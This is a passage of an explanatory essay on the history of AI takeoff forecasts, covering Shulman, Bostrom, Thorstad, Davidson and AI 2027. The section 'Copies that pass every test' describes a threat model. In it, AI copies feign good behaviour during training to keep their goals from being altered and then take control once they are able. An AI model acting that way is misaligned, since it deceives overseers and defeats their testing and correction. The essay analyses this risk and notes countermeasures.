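His timeline also affected his estimate of the danger. *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more* quotes him as saying that in the 2000s, when he hoped people would have 40 or 50 years to prepare, he might have put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at 10%. An error about when AI would arrive could therefore also make a forecast of its risks too optimistic.

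#### Brains that simply got bigger

In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom spent much of their paper on whether human intelligence was a lucky accident. In 2023 Shulman told Patel that this complication was not very important. He repeated that octopuses had evolved considerable intelligence separately, and noted that engineers don't have to evolve cells or brains.

Patel asked whether the step from an octopus to a person might be the hard one, a question the 2012 paper had left open. Shulman cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counted the neurons in many species and described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and children spend longer learning, which Shulman compared to training a larger model for longer.

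He also explained why other animals had not done the same. If an animal has a 50% chance of dying every three months, only about one in 1,000 will survive a childhood of 30 months. Spending a long time learning is therefore extremely risky for a mouse. By contrast, an AI company's training costs rise roughly in proportion to the amount of training.

The comparison makes a sudden barrier between animal and human intelligence less likely, but it doesn't show that size alone is enough. Shulman gave language and culture a large role, since they let people learn from what earlier generations discovered. Language models get the same advantage from their training text.

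### An explosion that starts early

In the early papers, an intelligence explosion usually began with human-level AI. In 2023 Shulman said that human-level AI would come "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion". An AI without any human weaknesses could work 168 hours a week and would have read far more than any person. Long before such an AI existed, companies could use enormous numbers of weaker AIs for parts of AI research, such as writing training problems and testing programs.

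Shulman thinks the important point comes when AI contributes about as much as the human researchers do, raising their productivity by 50% to 100%. METR found that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the company may have reached roughly that point. The evidence is incomplete, and a single speed-up doesn't show that the next one will be larger.

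Shulman expected further speed-ups because of an analysis of the chip industry that he first attempted at MIRI around 2013. Economists later found that computing power per dollar had risen about a millionfold while the research effort needed to keep it growing rose only 18-fold. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so each doubling needed about 16% more research effort than the last (18^(1/20) ≈ 1.16).

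If AIs did all the research, doubling the computing power would also double the number of researchers. Each doubling would then take 58% as long as the one before (1.16 ÷ 2). If the first took 24 months, the next three would take about 14, 8 and 5 months.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) used the same 18-fold figure as evidence against an intelligence explosion, considering it a prime example of good ideas becoming harder to find. Similarly, each billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

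Thorstad and Shulman agree that research gets harder but disagree about whether a growing supply of AI researchers would more than compensate. Shulman's calculation works only if AIs can replace people throughout the research process and nothing else runs short. Taken literally, it also implies infinitely many doublings in less than five years, so something must eventually stop the doublings. Shulman accepted this and expected software improvements to slow near their limit, but he thought AI would be far beyond human ability by then.

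Thorstad's other historical example is a well-known 1960 model, which projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 was a little over 8 billion. Bostrom used a similar curve in *Superintelligence*, on which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. The population example shows that a curve can fit past growth and still predict later growth badly, though it doesn't show when AI progress will level off.

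#### Favourable and critical retrospectives

Early reviewers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) could judge its reasoning but could not yet check its forecasts against events. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book favourably in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Thorstad, writing after ChatGPT's release, was willing to assume that AI might approach human intelligence but disputed the growth that was supposed to follow.

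*BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, a speculative blog essay, criticizes the old picture on different grounds. It describes that picture as one AI that rapidly improves itself and comes to dominate humanity, and calls the evidence that a slow takeoff has begun instead "pretty definitive".

Whether this counts against Bostrom depends on when the takeoff starts. He thought it highly likely that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within minutes to years, which nobody can test until human-level AI exists. The essay's argument is stronger against people who expected little change until one project suddenly pulled ahead. Shulman later took the view that we would also expect a slow beginning if the explosion starts with weaker AI, and that it could still become fast.

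### Copies that pass every test

Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms suggested that a copy might accept deletion if others carried on its aims. In 2023 he reused this idea to explain how AI might take over.

Developers constantly start and delete AIs, so no single instance can expect to survive. But an instance might care about a change in the world that later AIs could bring about. It would then have a reason to behave well throughout training, because otherwise developers would alter it and its goal would disappear. If the AIs later had a chance to take control, good behaviour would no longer serve that goal. Shulman, borrowing from Karnofsky, compared this to King Lear's daughters, who flattered him until he had given them his kingdom and then treated him badly.

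This removes much of the reassurance in the 2010 argument. Testing one copy tells an owner about all the others, but if the tested copy behaves well only because it lacks power, the result is misleading for all of them. Shulman did not think such AIs were inevitable, since developers could set up situations in which a dishonest AI would wrongly expect to get away with misbehaving, and train it on the results. He also noted that evolution and experience have given many people real concern for their children, not just a wish for the pleasant feelings that come with it.

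### From a questionnaire to a scenario

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, written for Open Philanthropy, grew out of earlier work by Shulman, who also advised him. Davidson's median estimate was that about three years would pass between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He modelled the years of partial automation before human-level AI, whereas Shulman and Sandberg had concentrated in 2010 on the day the first human-level AI started running.

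Epoch AI hosts a version of Davidson's model that lets visitors enter their own assumptions. This revives part of what Rayhawk and Salamon wanted from The Uncertain Future. The main improvement is that budgets, chips and algorithms now affect the forecast date for AI in general, not only for a copied brain.

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, also uses many of the older ideas. Language-model agents fill the role that Hanson and Shulman gave to emulations. They take over most of the research at a fictional American company, which runs huge numbers of copies of them. China steals one of the company's models, and the company is tempted to neglect safety because it fears losing the race. The story has two endings, one in which the company keeps racing and one in which it slows down.

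However, the scenario is the kind of detailed story that Rayhawk and colleagues distrusted in 2009. Its authors also kept the older method, publishing separate forecasts with probabilities. They used the story to show how those forecasts might fit together, which is hard to show with a set of probability curves.

In a 2023 interview, Shulman suggested a different kind of race. He thought two companies would gain a great deal by combining their computers, because a single AI research effort could share every discovery. He imagined one very large company or a consortium, probably with government supervision. By late 2026 the leading companies had agreed to cooperate on some safety measures but still trained their models separately.

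### What the early forecasts left out

*Superintelligence* does not include learning from human text among its five routes. Bostrom did consider an AI that reached human level before reading the internet and could then improve very quickly by reading everything on it. Language models instead gained most of their general ability by training on internet text.

Muehlhauser and Salamon came close by listing massive datasets, and Legg by expecting a general method that could use them, but none of them described a program that would learn many skills by predicting the next word.

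The researcher Paul Christiano came closer on training methods. Commenting on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* in 2014, he estimated that $500 billion would buy enough supercomputers to get within 10 to 20 orders of magnitude of rerunning evolution. He suggested that gradient descent, which adjusts all of a neural network's numbers at once, might close ten orders of magnitude of that gap. Judging each creature in an hour instead of a lifetime might close another five, and a better choice of mutations a few more. He thought there was more than a 1% chance that a good theory of evolution would have made the project possible with the computers of the time.

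The early papers also contain little about the possibility that the public would use general-purpose AI for years before it reached human level, as people have done with ChatGPT since November 2022. Hanson and Legg were exceptions. Hanson expected an early period in which machines mostly helped people with their jobs, and Legg explicitly described an intermediate stage, which he called "proto-AGI".

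Public use matters because it pays for better models, as Shulman told Patel in 2023, when this was already happening. A technology company might gain a billion dollars from one percentage point of the search market, which would justify a much larger training run. He also warned that a partly capable AI can be almost worthless for some jobs. For example, a self-driving car with ten times as many accidents as a human driver would cost more in insurance than it saved in wages.

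The early forecasters expected AI to be expensive at first, but they underestimated the expense. The largest computer budget suggested in The Uncertain Future was $500 million.

By 2023 Shulman was nearly certain that there would be a billion-dollar training run, and he thought the industry could reach $100 billion by using more of its existing chip factories for AI. Nvidia's revenue was then about $25 billion a year. Fortune reported that it was $96.2 billion in the three months to July 2026.
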